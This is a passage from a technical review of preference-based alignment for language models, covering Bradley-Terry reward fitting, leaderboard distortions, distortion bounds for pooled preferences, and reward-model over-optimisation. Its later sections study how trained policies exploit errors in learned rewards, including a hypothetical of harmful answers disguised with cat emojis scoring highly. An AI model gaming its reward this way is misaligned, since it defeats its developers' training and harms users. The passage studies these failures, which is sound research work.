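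Changing the data can restore Pareto optimality under strong conditions. For linear rewards, Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality holds, even for pairs not in the data, if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal length, and at least two voters' preferences point in different directions. Under these conditions, a voter's loss depends only on the length of the learned reward vector and the angle between it and the voter's preference direction. If the reward vector contradicted a unanimous preference, tilting it towards that preference without changing its length would bring it closer to every voter's direction and lower the total loss.

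Developers can give all differences between embeddings the same length by dividing each one by its length. Covering the directions evenly is harder and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. Hollender and Kraiczy leave a reweighted loss for ordinary datasets to future work. The lengths may also vary at random, as long as they follow the same bounded distribution in every direction and for every voter. If the lengths depend on the direction, Pareto optimality can fail even when the directions are uniform, as their counterexample shows.

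Even under these ideal conditions, the fit can violate pairwise majority consistency, which requires the scores to follow the majority on every pair whenever those majorities form a consistent ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether this axiom is desirable here. If 51% of the votes favoured one direction and 49% another, the axiom would require the reward to follow the first direction entirely, and a small shift in votes would reverse the reward's direction. A compromise may be better.

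### Which models meet on a leaderboard

Public leaderboards use the same statistics to rank whole language models. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) describes Bradley-Terry as the common framework for leaderboards that use pairwise votes. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks models by users' choices between data analyses, fits a version of Bradley-Terry that also corrects for each analysis's position.

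In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million Chatbot Arena contests between 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. The researchers, some of whom had submitted models to the site, found that models from OpenAI and Google reached daily sampling rates of up to 34%, ten times the highest rate for models from the Allen Institute for AI. The site had cut the sampling rates of 205 of the 243 models to almost zero, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

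Tang and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena votes do not follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so unequal sampling can change the values the scores converge to as well as their precision. Singh and colleagues simulated one way this can happen, with four models and a gradual shift from one kind of task to another. Model B beats model D 90% of the time on the first task but 20% on the second. When D is retired halfway through, B's record includes its early wins against D but not the later losses it would have had. The final ranking places B and C higher, and A and D lower, than if D had stayed.

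A second simulation has seven models whose contests do follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The fit recovers the true ranking when 2,000 contests are spread across all the pairs, but puts the bottom four models in the wrong order when the same number are restricted to a few pairs. Here the error comes from too little information, and more votes would remove it if the pairs linked all the models.

The choice of prompts can also distort a leaderboard. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) expands a public benchmark with redundant prompts chosen to hurt a particular model. The top model then falls down the Elo rankings, but ratings based on the equilibrium of a game between prompts and models do not change. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) traces this property to an earlier method, Nash averaging, in which repeated entries do not affect the ratings of the others.

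Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena return to a sampling rule its organisers had proposed, which favours the pairs whose results are most uncertain. This rule reduces noise faster, but it deliberately shows some pairs more often than others. If the organisers want the scores to refer to a fixed mix of pairs, they need to reweight the votes. Reweighting cannot make up for missing votes on pairs that users never saw.

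## How badly can one score serve people who disagree?

People's choices don't always reveal which response has the highest average utility, because the logistic curve levels off for strong preferences. Someone who values one response 4 units of utility above another picks it 98% of the time. With a gap of 10, they pick it 99.995% of the time, so a preference two and a half times as strong changes fewer than two choices in a hundred.

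Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe a population in which 70% of people prefer response A to response B by 1 and the other 30% prefer B by some larger amount M. If M is 10, A's average utility is 2.3 below B's (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3). Yet A wins 51.2% of the comparisons, because the majority choose A 73.1% of the time (0.7 × 0.731 ≈ 0.512) and the minority almost never do. A population in which everyone prefers A by 0.047 would produce the same percentage. Raising M further lowers A's average utility relative to B's without limit but hardly changes how often A wins.

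Procaccia and colleagues prove that no training method can always recover average rewards, even with two annotators, two responses and unlimited data. Suppose A wins 60% of the comparisons and each annotator supplies half of them. This could happen if both annotators prefer A by 0.41, or if one prefers A by 9 and the other prefers B by 1.39. A's average lead is 0.41 in the first case and 3.8 in the second. With two equally weighted annotators, the response that wins most comparisons does have the higher average reward. With groups of unequal size, it can have the lower one, as in the 70/30 example. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous choices, whatever continuous curve links rewards to choices.

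A perfect fit does not help either. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally large groups judge summaries of different lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries beat both short and long ones 50.3% of the time, while short and long summaries tie. One set of Bradley-Terry scores matches all three percentages exactly, and medium scores highest even though it has the lowest average utility. The damage would be slight because medium's lead is only 0.013, which raises its odds by about 14% at a KL weight of λ = 0.1.

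### Distortion

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) adapts a concept from voting theory to measure how much such mistakes can reduce utility. In the paper's model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The higher the sharpness β, the more reliably people choose the response they value more. At β = 5, a person picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons.

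A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population on which it does worst. If training limits the KL divergence from the reference policy, the best policy used for comparison must stay within the same limit. Gölz and colleagues use a fixed limit, while most developers use a penalty, but they prove that every solution with a penalty is also a solution for some limit.

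The main proofs replace the logistic curve with two straight lines. For utility gaps between 0 and 1, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope β/4. It lies above the straight line joining its values at 0 and 1, which has slope s = σ(β) − ½. Using the first line for people who prefer x and the second for people who prefer y gives, for every person,

σ(β(u(x) − u(y))) − ½ ≤ (β/4) · u(x) − s · u(y).

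The right side is linear in the utilities, so we can average over people. Writing U for average utility,

P(x ≻ y) − ½ ≤ (β/4) · U(x) − s · U(y).

If at least half the choices favour x, the left side is zero or more, so U(y) is at most K times U(x), where

K = β/(4s) = (β/2)(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β).

A majority can therefore prefer the response with the lower average utility, but the other response's average utility is at most K times as high. At β = 5, K is about 2.5.

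### What no method can avoid

Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below K if each person makes one comparison. Their proof uses a case in which one valuable response is hidden among many poor ones. For β = 5, suppose 19.9% of people value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority's strong preference for a then cancels the majority's mild preference against it, and every pair of responses splits 50/50.

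Response a has an average utility of 0.199, and each of the others has 0.080. But the comparisons look like coin flips, so relabelling the responses would not change the data. With m responses, any method must give the best response a probability of at most 1/m under some labelling. As m grows, the method's average utility falls towards 0.080, and its distortion approaches 2.5. Replacing 0.1 with ever smaller utilities, and adjusting the minority's share to match, brings the distortion up to K.

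If each person makes several comparisons, a method could look for a pattern in each person's answers that reveals the value of a. Even then, the bound holds for any method that gives a probability of at most 1/m to a response that loses to every other response by majority. RLHF and the Nash method both meet this condition, and the Nash method attains K exactly.

Gölz and colleagues suggest a β of about 4.6, assuming people pick the worst response over the best 1% of the time. K is then 2.3, which they consider quite reasonable as a worst case. This figure depends on treating utilities as comparable between people. It also depends on where zero is set, because adding 1 to every utility would shrink every ratio.

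### RLHF without a KL limit

Without a KL limit, RLHF puts all the policy's probability on the response with the highest fitted score. If the compared responses are independent draws from μ, this response also has the highest average win rate. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is then at most K², or 6.4 at β = 5. The proof uses the linear bound twice. First, the winner wins at least half its comparisons on average, so the average utility of a response drawn from μ is at most K times the winner's. Second, the proof compares the winner with the best response through the opponents they share, which adds another factor of K.

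They also construct populations for which RLHF's distortion is at least 3.5 at β = 5 and grows roughly in proportion to β. For large β, the worst-case distortion is therefore between order β and order β². The following population comes from that construction.

| | Share of people | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 19.9% | 0.58 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 15.7% | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Group 3 | 64.4% | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
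| Average utility | | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

People split evenly between a and b, and between b and c. If Group 3 likes c very slightly more than the table shows, c narrowly beats b. When nearly all the draws from μ are b, the scores depend almost entirely on how often people prefer each response to b. c then ranks first, even though its average utility is less than a third of a's and 59% of people would pick a over c.

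Even the K² ceiling no longer holds if developers choose which pairs to compare. Gölz and colleagues build a chain of responses in which a majority prefers each response to the one before, even though average utility falls at each step. The first response gives each of three equally large groups a utility of 1/3. To make the next response, they cut the utility of a group with the highest utility to zero and give each of the other two a little less than half of what that group lost. This makes two groups slightly better off and one much worse off.

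At β = 5, the tenth response in the chain has an average utility of 0.17, about half that of the first, although no majority along the chain exceeds roughly 55%. If nearly all the comparisons are between neighbours, the scores rise along the chain and RLHF selects the last response. A long enough chain brings its average utility arbitrarily close to zero. The same results apply to leaderboards that fit Bradley-Terry scores, where the top-ranked language model could be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one.

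### A common rival that the policy rarely produces

A KL limit creates another problem, because the response with the best score may be out of reach. Training then selects among responses that the scores may describe badly. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Their construction needs only three kinds of response. The example below uses β = 5 and a minority of 3%, about half the size of the minority in their proof.

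| | Share of people | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | | 0.194 | 0.030 | 0.970 |

Let c make up 98.7% of the draws from μ, and a and b about 0.7% each. Almost every comparison that involves a or b is then against c. Response b wins 3.6% of its comparisons with c, and a wins 3.2%. The majority picks c over either of them almost every time, which puts it on the flat part of the curve, so its mild preference for a over b affects these win rates much less than the minority's strong preference for b does. In a direct comparison, 71% of people would choose a over b, but only about one comparison in 11,000 pairs them. The fitted score for b is therefore 0.028 higher than the score for a, and the score for c is 3.3 higher than the score for b.

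Without a KL limit, this mistake would be harmless, because c has both the highest score and the highest average utility. But suppose the reference policy produces a and b about equally often and almost never produces c. Suppose the KL limit lets the policy move entirely to a or entirely to b, but not produce c often enough to matter. RLHF then moves the policy to b, which gives an average utility of 0.030. Moving it to a would have given 0.194, 6.5 times as much.

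As β grows, the majority's choices against c become more lopsided, and a smaller minority is enough to lift b above a. In the proof, the majority values a at 1/β and the minority's share is 10/(10 + e^β), so b's average utility shrinks like e^−β while a's shrinks only like 1/β. The ratio of a's average utility to b's is e^β/(10β), which is 220 at β = 10 and more than 20,000 at β = 15. At β = 5 it is only 3, less than the 6.5 above, because the proof's minority is then about 6% of the population.

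The distortion ratio makes the damage look larger than it is on the utility scale. At β = 10, RLHF achieves a utility of 0.0005 when 0.1 was available, and the loss in this construction is always below 1/β. The ratio grows very large because its denominator, the utility RLHF achieves, approaches zero.

The construction also needs c to be extraordinarily rare under the reference policy. In the example, b scores only 0.028 higher than a, so training has to optimise very hard to separate them. With a KL penalty, making b 20 times as likely as a requires a penalty weight λ of about 0.009, which also multiplies the odds of c against b by about 10^154. Unless the reference policy practically never produces c, the trained policy moves to c, which satisfies everyone but the small minority.

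The proof avoids this by setting π_ref(c) below e^(−2e^β), or about 10^−129 at β = 5. If π_ref(c) were one in a million, a policy with a KL limit of log 2 could produce c about 7% of the time. That alone would add 0.066 to average utility, more than twice what b provides.

### How much mismatch matters

Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the sampling distribution μ and the reference policy π_ref are the same. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) answers this question for a version of RLHF that clips rewards to a set range. Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities μ and π_ref assign to a response. In a representative regime of KL regularisation, the distortion grows in proportion to βB, apart from logarithmic factors. When μ and π_ref are identical, the distortion is of order β. No method can improve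 on this by more than a constant factor, since K also grows like β/2.

The two papers are compatible. In the three-response construction, μ(c) is close to 1 and π_ref(c) is below e^(−2e^β), so B grows exponentially with β. Oko and colleagues conclude that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch and is not a basic property of RLHF. Some loss is unavoidable when the distributions differ, but *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes it as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

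This is the better guide to ordinary practice, because few developers would compare responses that their model has essentially no chance of producing. It also gives a reason to bring the reference policy closer to μ, as Rafailov and colleagues did in their dialogue experiment.

It is less clear how large B is for real language models. The log ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens (the word fragments a model produces one at a time). If two models differ by an average of 0.1 per token on a 300-token answer, B has to be at least 30. Much of that difference may be in wording that nobody cares about, and then a bound based on B would be too pessimistic. A developer who wants the guarantee for matching distributions can draw the compared responses from the reference policy.

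### Majority choices as a guide to the average

Aouad and colleagues make an assumption about how people differ instead of limiting the mismatch. They first work out which people the standard fit favours. Suppose each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and the feature differences between compared responses follow a normal distribution. The fitted weights are then proportional to an average of everyone's weights in which each person counts according to the variance of their choices. A choice with a 50% probability has a variance of 0.25, and one with a 99% probability has a variance of about 0.01. The fit therefore favours undecided people over people with strong preferences.

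People with extremely strong preferences still influence the fit, so Aouad and colleagues overstate the effect when they say that the fit ignores them. In their formula, a person's weight falls in inverse proportion to the strength of an already strong preference, so the person's total influence levels off. In the 70/30 example, the minority still casts 30% of the votes however large M becomes.

The sign estimator uses only which response won each comparison. It picks the scores that rank the winner above the loser in as many comparisons as possible, and it counts every mistake equally, however large the gap between the two scores. The method assumes that people's utilities vary symmetrically around the population average, so deviations in one direction are as common as equal deviations in the other. Under this assumption, two responses with equal average utility split the population 50/50,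 and raising one response's average raises its share of the choices. The majority therefore always prefers the response with the higher average utility. Ranking responses by average utility agrees with the majority on every pair, so the estimator recovers that ranking, given enough data.

When utilities are weighted sums of features, it also recovers the average weights up to scale. This is enough for training, because doubling every score has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving λ. The standard fit can still be biased even when symmetry holds.

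Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on simulated personas calibrated to real people, without imposing symmetry. The angle between the estimated and true average weights was 41°, compared with 63° for the standard fit, and disagreement with the population's average preferences fell from 12% of pairs to 8%. An error of 41° is still large, and the sign estimator does not help when an intense minority opposes a mild majority. In the 70/30 example, it would also pick A, because A wins 51.2% of the comparisons.

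### Who bears the loss

Even a policy with the highest possible average utility can serve some people badly. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) argue that a single reward lets a majority's preferences override a minority's. They prove a lower bound on how much worse off a group is under a policy trained on one pooled reward than under a policy trained for that group alone. The bound rises as the group's choices become more distinctive and as its share of the population shrinks.

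Part of what they call an impossibility result would hold for any shared policy. If two groups want opposite things, no single policy can give both groups what they most want, even if the developers know each group's utilities perfectly.

Their experiment with film reviews is stronger evidence against pooling. The majority wanted positive reviews and cared little about length, while the minority wanted short reviews and cared little about sentiment. A short, positive review would have satisfied both groups, but the policy trained on a single reward produced very positive reviews without keeping them short.

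MaxMin-RLHF first estimates several reward functions by alternating between guessing which group each piece of feedback came from and refitting each group's rewards. It then trains one policy to maximize the worst-off group's expected reward minus the KL penalty. Chakraborty and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 and on Tulu2-7B, a larger open language model, and report that it outperformed existing methods.

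Shirali and colleagues object that adding 5 to all of one group's rewards leaves that group's choices unchanged but can change which group the max-min rule counts as worst off. Suppose Group 1 values A at 3 and B at 1, while Group 2 values A at 1 and B at 2. If we add 5 to Group 2's rewards, the rule chooses A, because A's lowest reward is 3 and B's is 1. If we add 5 to Group 1's rewards, it chooses B, whose lowest reward is 2 compared with 1 for A. The average favours A in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards (plus a constant) avoid this problem, and they use this result to argue for the average.

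A developer can still protect minorities by fixing a common zero, such as the utility of a standard response, but must justify that choice. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) measures welfare relative to a random choice between the two options. It then maximises average welfare subject to limits on how much any person or group may lose. Protecting the worst-off person is a special case. The method requires an estimate of each person's preferences and assumes that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same features.

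Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, drop the requirement that everyone receive answers from the same distribution. Their method, GLHF, uses a person's known group memberships to decide how often to give each response. Groups can overlap, so someone might be both a parent and a coffee expert. Solving the problem separately for each group would give that person two conflicting policies, and treating every combination of K groups as its own group could create 2^K separate problems.

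GLHF keeps one candidate distribution per group and serves each person a weighted mixture of the candidates for their groups. After a person makes a comparison, it updates the candidates and weights for all their groups. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough data, GLHF keeps distortion to at most β(1 + e^−β)/(2(1 − e^−β)) in every group at once. Each group's distortion is measured against the best single distribution for that group, and the bound equals the best that Gölz and colleagues found for a whole population. The data needed grow only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of the population. If a group's members share a favourite response that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1.

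They tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and on ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", which a language model produced while playing different personas. They simulated one comparison per respondent and measured utility from held-out ratings. The table shows the distortion for the worst-served group when simulated people always choose the option they rated higher.

| Method | Coffee | Sky answers |
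|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash method | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, both methods that ignored groups served the worst-off group less well than handing out the four coffees at random, even though they raised average utility across the population. These losses are still much smaller than the theory's worst cases. At β = 4, the Nash method's figure for coffee was 1.27, while the theory allows a distortion of up to 2.07 even for the population as a whole. The experiments did not include RLHF, and the researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at some of the data. Choosing among four coffees is also far easier than choosing among all the answers a language model could write.

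## What goes wrong when training moves the policy away from the compared responses?

Even if everyone shares one true reward and chooses exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, training can produce a bad policy. A fitted reward model is most accurate on the kinds of response that annotators compared often. Where comparisons were scarce, its mistakes go uncorrected, and it scores some responses far too high. Training favours high-scoring responses, so it reinforces these overrated ones along with the good ones.

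*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four responses. Annotators make 100 comparisons between responses from the reference policy.

| Response | Share under the reference policy | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, common and decent | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, rare and excellent | 0.5% | 1 | 0 |
| C, rare and bad | 0.5% | 0 | 1 |
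| D, common and bad | 49% | 0 | 0 |

The reward model can represent only two scoring functions, the true one and one that swaps the scores of B and C. There is a 13% chance that neither B nor C appears in any of the 100 comparisons. In that case, both functions fit the data equally well, and the developer may end up with the wrong one, as in the table. The optimal policies for that learned reward are as follows.

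| KL weight λ | Share of C | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At first the policy mostly replaces D with A, which is a real improvement. As λ falls further, the policy shifts mostly to C. The learned reward keeps rising while the true reward collapses, a pattern known as over-optimisation.

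### The gold-model experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this pattern. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score. Because the gold model gives each response a single score, preference cycles and disagreement between people cannot explain any decline in it.

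Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold score, measured from its starting value, followed two curves:

- best-of-n sampling: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the proxy and the method. Setting the derivatives to zero gives peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning, so a smaller b means a later and higher peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed it at n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve cannot hold very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

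Larger proxies had a smaller b, and b changed smoothly enough to predict the peak score from the proxy's size. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Training on the same data four times had no effect on the gold score, while four times as much new data improved it substantially. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

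Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in the gold score mainly to relationships that hold in the training data but break down outside it. For instance, longer answers might be better throughout the comparisons, so the proxy rewards length even after extra length has stopped helping. Random noise in the scores would not produce these curves. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would still raise the gold score, but by less than the proxy score. If the noise and the gold score had equal variances, the gold score would rise by half as much as the proxy score on average.

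### What later experiments changed

The reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that have no separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score and found that the curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d fit about as well as the curve, so the results are not evidence for Gao's formula in particular.

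Larger reward models also helped in a more recent training recipe. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The policy raised its reward by writing longer answers when trained against the smallest reward model, while training against the largest kept answer lengths much more stable and gave the best style-corrected score on ArenaHard, a chatbot benchmark.

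The finding that policy size hardly matters looks less secure. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) examines reward models that are language models and write out their reasoning before they judge. Of the policies trained against these, one with 8 billion parameters reached the highest peak but began to decline around step 130, compared with step 320 for one with 4 billion. Two smaller policies peaked near the end of the run. However, Gao and colleagues located their peaks by KL divergence, not by training step, and a larger policy may move further from its starting point in each step, so both results could be right.

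Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, the gain over the reference policy is then at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

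where p is the share of all responses that are possible answers to a given prompt. Roughly speaking, a KL limit of K is enough to select the best of e^K draws, and the best of N normal draws lies about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. But M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and they give no reason to choose any other response. Aouad and colleagues prove that some datasets and policies come within a constant factor of this limit. The KL limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Multiplying the comparisons by 500, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M by only 40%.

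Tests of the formula used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and log M explained 99.0%. That difference is too small to favour either, but √log M fit better for the larger proxies. The growth is clearly slow, since √M explained only 80%. The tests used simulated labels and reweighted or selected existing responses, so they do not establish whether the law holds for human judgments and full reinforcement learning.

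The theory explains why gains level off but not why they turn into losses. In the theory, each response's score is its expected true reward given the data, so a response that nobody has compared gets an average score. The average learned reward then equals the average true reward for any policy, so more optimisation can't hurt. A trained network isn't guaranteed to score unfamiliar responses this way.

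### A small error on the data, a large regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) study how accurate a reward model would have to be to rule out a bad policy. They define a reward model's error as its average distance from the true reward on the training distribution, divided by the reward's range. A policy's regret is its shortfall from the best policy, scaled so that the worst policy has a regret of 1. They call a training distribution safe for error ε and regret L if every reward model with error below ε leads to a policy with regret below L.

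In the four-response example, the learned reward is wrong only on B and C, so its average error is 0.01. Without a KL penalty, the policy always produces C and has a regret of 1.

There is some good news. If the training distribution gives every response some probability, a small enough ε makes it safe. Fluri and colleagues prove that it is enough to have

ε < (L/√2) · κ · (probability of the rarest case in the data),

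where κ is at most 1 and depends on the task. They also show that this condition cannot be loosened by more than a factor of √2. If the rarest case has a probability of one in a million and the developer will accept a regret of 0.1, the average error must be below 0.00000007. Language models can produce responses far rarer than that.

For any fixed ε, a distribution is unsafe whenever some policy has a regret of at least L and its responses have a combined probability below ε in the training data. The proof constructs a reward model that matches the true reward except on those responses, which it scores higher. Its average error stays small because those responses are rare in the data, but the bad policy is now optimal under the learned reward. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot whose training data include refusals of dangerous requests in all the usual styles. Harmful answers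 with a cat emoji in place of every space would be so rare that the reward model could rate them highly with almost no increase in training error.

Collecting data in other proportions may not help. Suppose ε is 0.01 and there are 100 harmful styles with no responses in common. At least one style then has a probability of 1% or less, whatever the proportions. No training distribution is safe if there are at least 1/ε harmful policies with no responses in common.

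A penalty for leaving the reference policy changes both results. If the data cover everything, the reference policy is not already optimal for the penalised objective, and the error is small enough, the trained policy is guaranteed to have less regret than the reference. This guarantee is useful, but weak if the reference is poor. In the negative result, a false reward must be large enough to outweigh the penalty. The responses of a worst-case policy must therefore be rarer, with a total probability of at most ε/(1 + C), where the constant C depends on the penalty and the task. When the responses are that rare, the data are still unsafe.

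These are worst-case results, because a distribution counts as unsafe if even one bad reward model fits it, however unlikely ordinary training is to find that model. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and that nobody has yet established how many real failures arise this way.

### New agents trained on an old reward

Developers often judge a reward model by the policy they trained with it. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) shows why this can mislead them. In the experiments, an agent and a reward model learned together, and simulated annotators compared samples of the agent's behaviour. The researchers then froze the reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

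One task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparison while keeping the number of comparisons the same. With more training, the original agent ran better, but the new agents did worse. Most of the comparisons then involved good running, and few showed how an agent gets from flailing to running. The researchers suggest that the reward model therefore gave poor guidance to the new agents, which started with random movements.

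In a smaller task, an agent on a grid earned reward for staying in one of two rooms, so the original agent rarely visited the other. Single reward networks sometimes gave spuriously high rewards there. Some new agents did better than the original, but almost as many earned nearly nothing. Averaging five reward networks shrank the spurious rewards, and every new agent then did at least as well as its original. Averaging hardly changed the original agent's performance, so a test on that agent alone would not have shown the difference.

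Both tasks are simple, and in the grid task, training the original agent for longer did not make the failures notably worse. But developers who train a new language model on an existing reward model are doing much the same thing as McKinney and colleagues did with their new agents. The old policy's success shows that the reward model worked on the responses that policy produced during training.

### What the KL penalty limits

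The KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. In their gold-model experiments, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty did little beyond slowing training, much like stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The KL penalty is weak partly because it grows with the logarithm of the change in probability. If a policy always produces one response, and that response has probability q under the reference, the KL divergence is log(1/q). This is 5.3 for response C and only 13.8 for a response with a probability of one in a million.

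*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can exploit errors in the learned reward even while staying close to the reference policy. The result concerns heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance that a response's score is too high by more than t is t⁻³. A policy could produce responses with errors above 1,000 in 1% of cases and otherwise behave like the reference. Its average score would rise by about 10 or more, at a KL divergence of 0.15. If it instead produced errors above a million in one case in 100,000, its average score would rise by at least as much, but the divergence would be only 0.0003. In the limit, the learned reward can grow without bound while the divergence goes to zero and the true reward gets no better than the reference policy's.

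If the chance of an error above t were e⁻ᵗ instead, both policies would have a divergence of about 10. More generally, when rewards are light-tailed, a small KL divergence allows only a small change in the average reward. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty makes true quality grow without bound.

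The reward models tested appeared to be light-tailed, based on scores for random text, scores for a language model's own responses, and a search for the highest-scoring text possible. Using the best text found 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02 but add 13.35 to the KL divergence, because the text was so improbable. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so it cannot rule out heavier tails.

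If the errors are light-tailed, the most likely explanation from Kwa and colleagues for the fall in gold score that Gao and colleagues saw is that errors are not independent of quality. Features that inflate the score, such as padding, may themselves make a response worse. The four-response example does not need extreme errors either, since all its rewards lie between 0 and 1. Catastrophic Goodhart is therefore more a warning about unbounded rewards than an explanation of ordinary over-optimisation. Capping the reward prevents it, though a cap can distort the goal when the true stakes are heavy-tailed, as with financial losses.

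### Penalising the probability ratio itself

A different measure of the distance between the policy π and the sampling distribution μ is tied directly to the reward model's error:

F = Σ π(y)² / μ(y).

F equals 1 when π and μ are the same, and F − 1 is called the χ² divergence (chi-squared). The error averaged over the policy's responses is the error averaged over μ with each response weighted by π(y)/μ(y). The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

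|average error under π| ≤ √F · (root-mean-square error under μ).

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use this inequality to isolate the error caused by moving away from the data. They bound the gap between the objective measured in training and the true one by the sum of three terms. The first comes from using finitely many prompts and responses, and the second from clipping extreme values in the KL estimate, which is commonly done to stabilise training. The third, reward shift, is the right-hand side of the inequality above, with prompts included in both distributions. Sampling more responses during training shrinks only the first term. New prompts can also cause reward shift without any change in the policy, because √F is at most the product of a factor for new prompts and one for new responses.

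For response C, F is 200 and the root-mean-square error in the example is 0.1, so the bound is 1.4. The actual error is 1. The bound can be much looser for long answers, because many changes in wording raise F without affecting the reward model's accuracy. F is always at least e^KL, so a policy with a KL divergence of 10 has an F of at least 22,000. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is then informative only if the root-mean-square error is below 0.7%.

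Huang and colleagues turn the inequality into a training method. They add a χ² penalty to the KL penalty, which in practice changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), their method, χPO, uses

π(y)/π_ref(y) + log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

and clips extreme differences. If rewards range from 0 to R, the KL penalty alone lets the optimal policy multiply a response's probability by as much as e^(R/λ), apart from constants. The combined penalty reduces this to about 1 + R/λ. For R = 1 and λ = 0.1, that is 11 instead of 22,000.

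In the four-response example with λ = 0.1, the combined penalty limits C's share to 2.9%, compared with 60% under KL alone, and raises the average true reward from 0.20 to 0.47. With KL alone, no choice of λ raises that average above 0.42. The χ² penalty also fails when it is too weak, with C's share reaching 24% at λ = 0.01.

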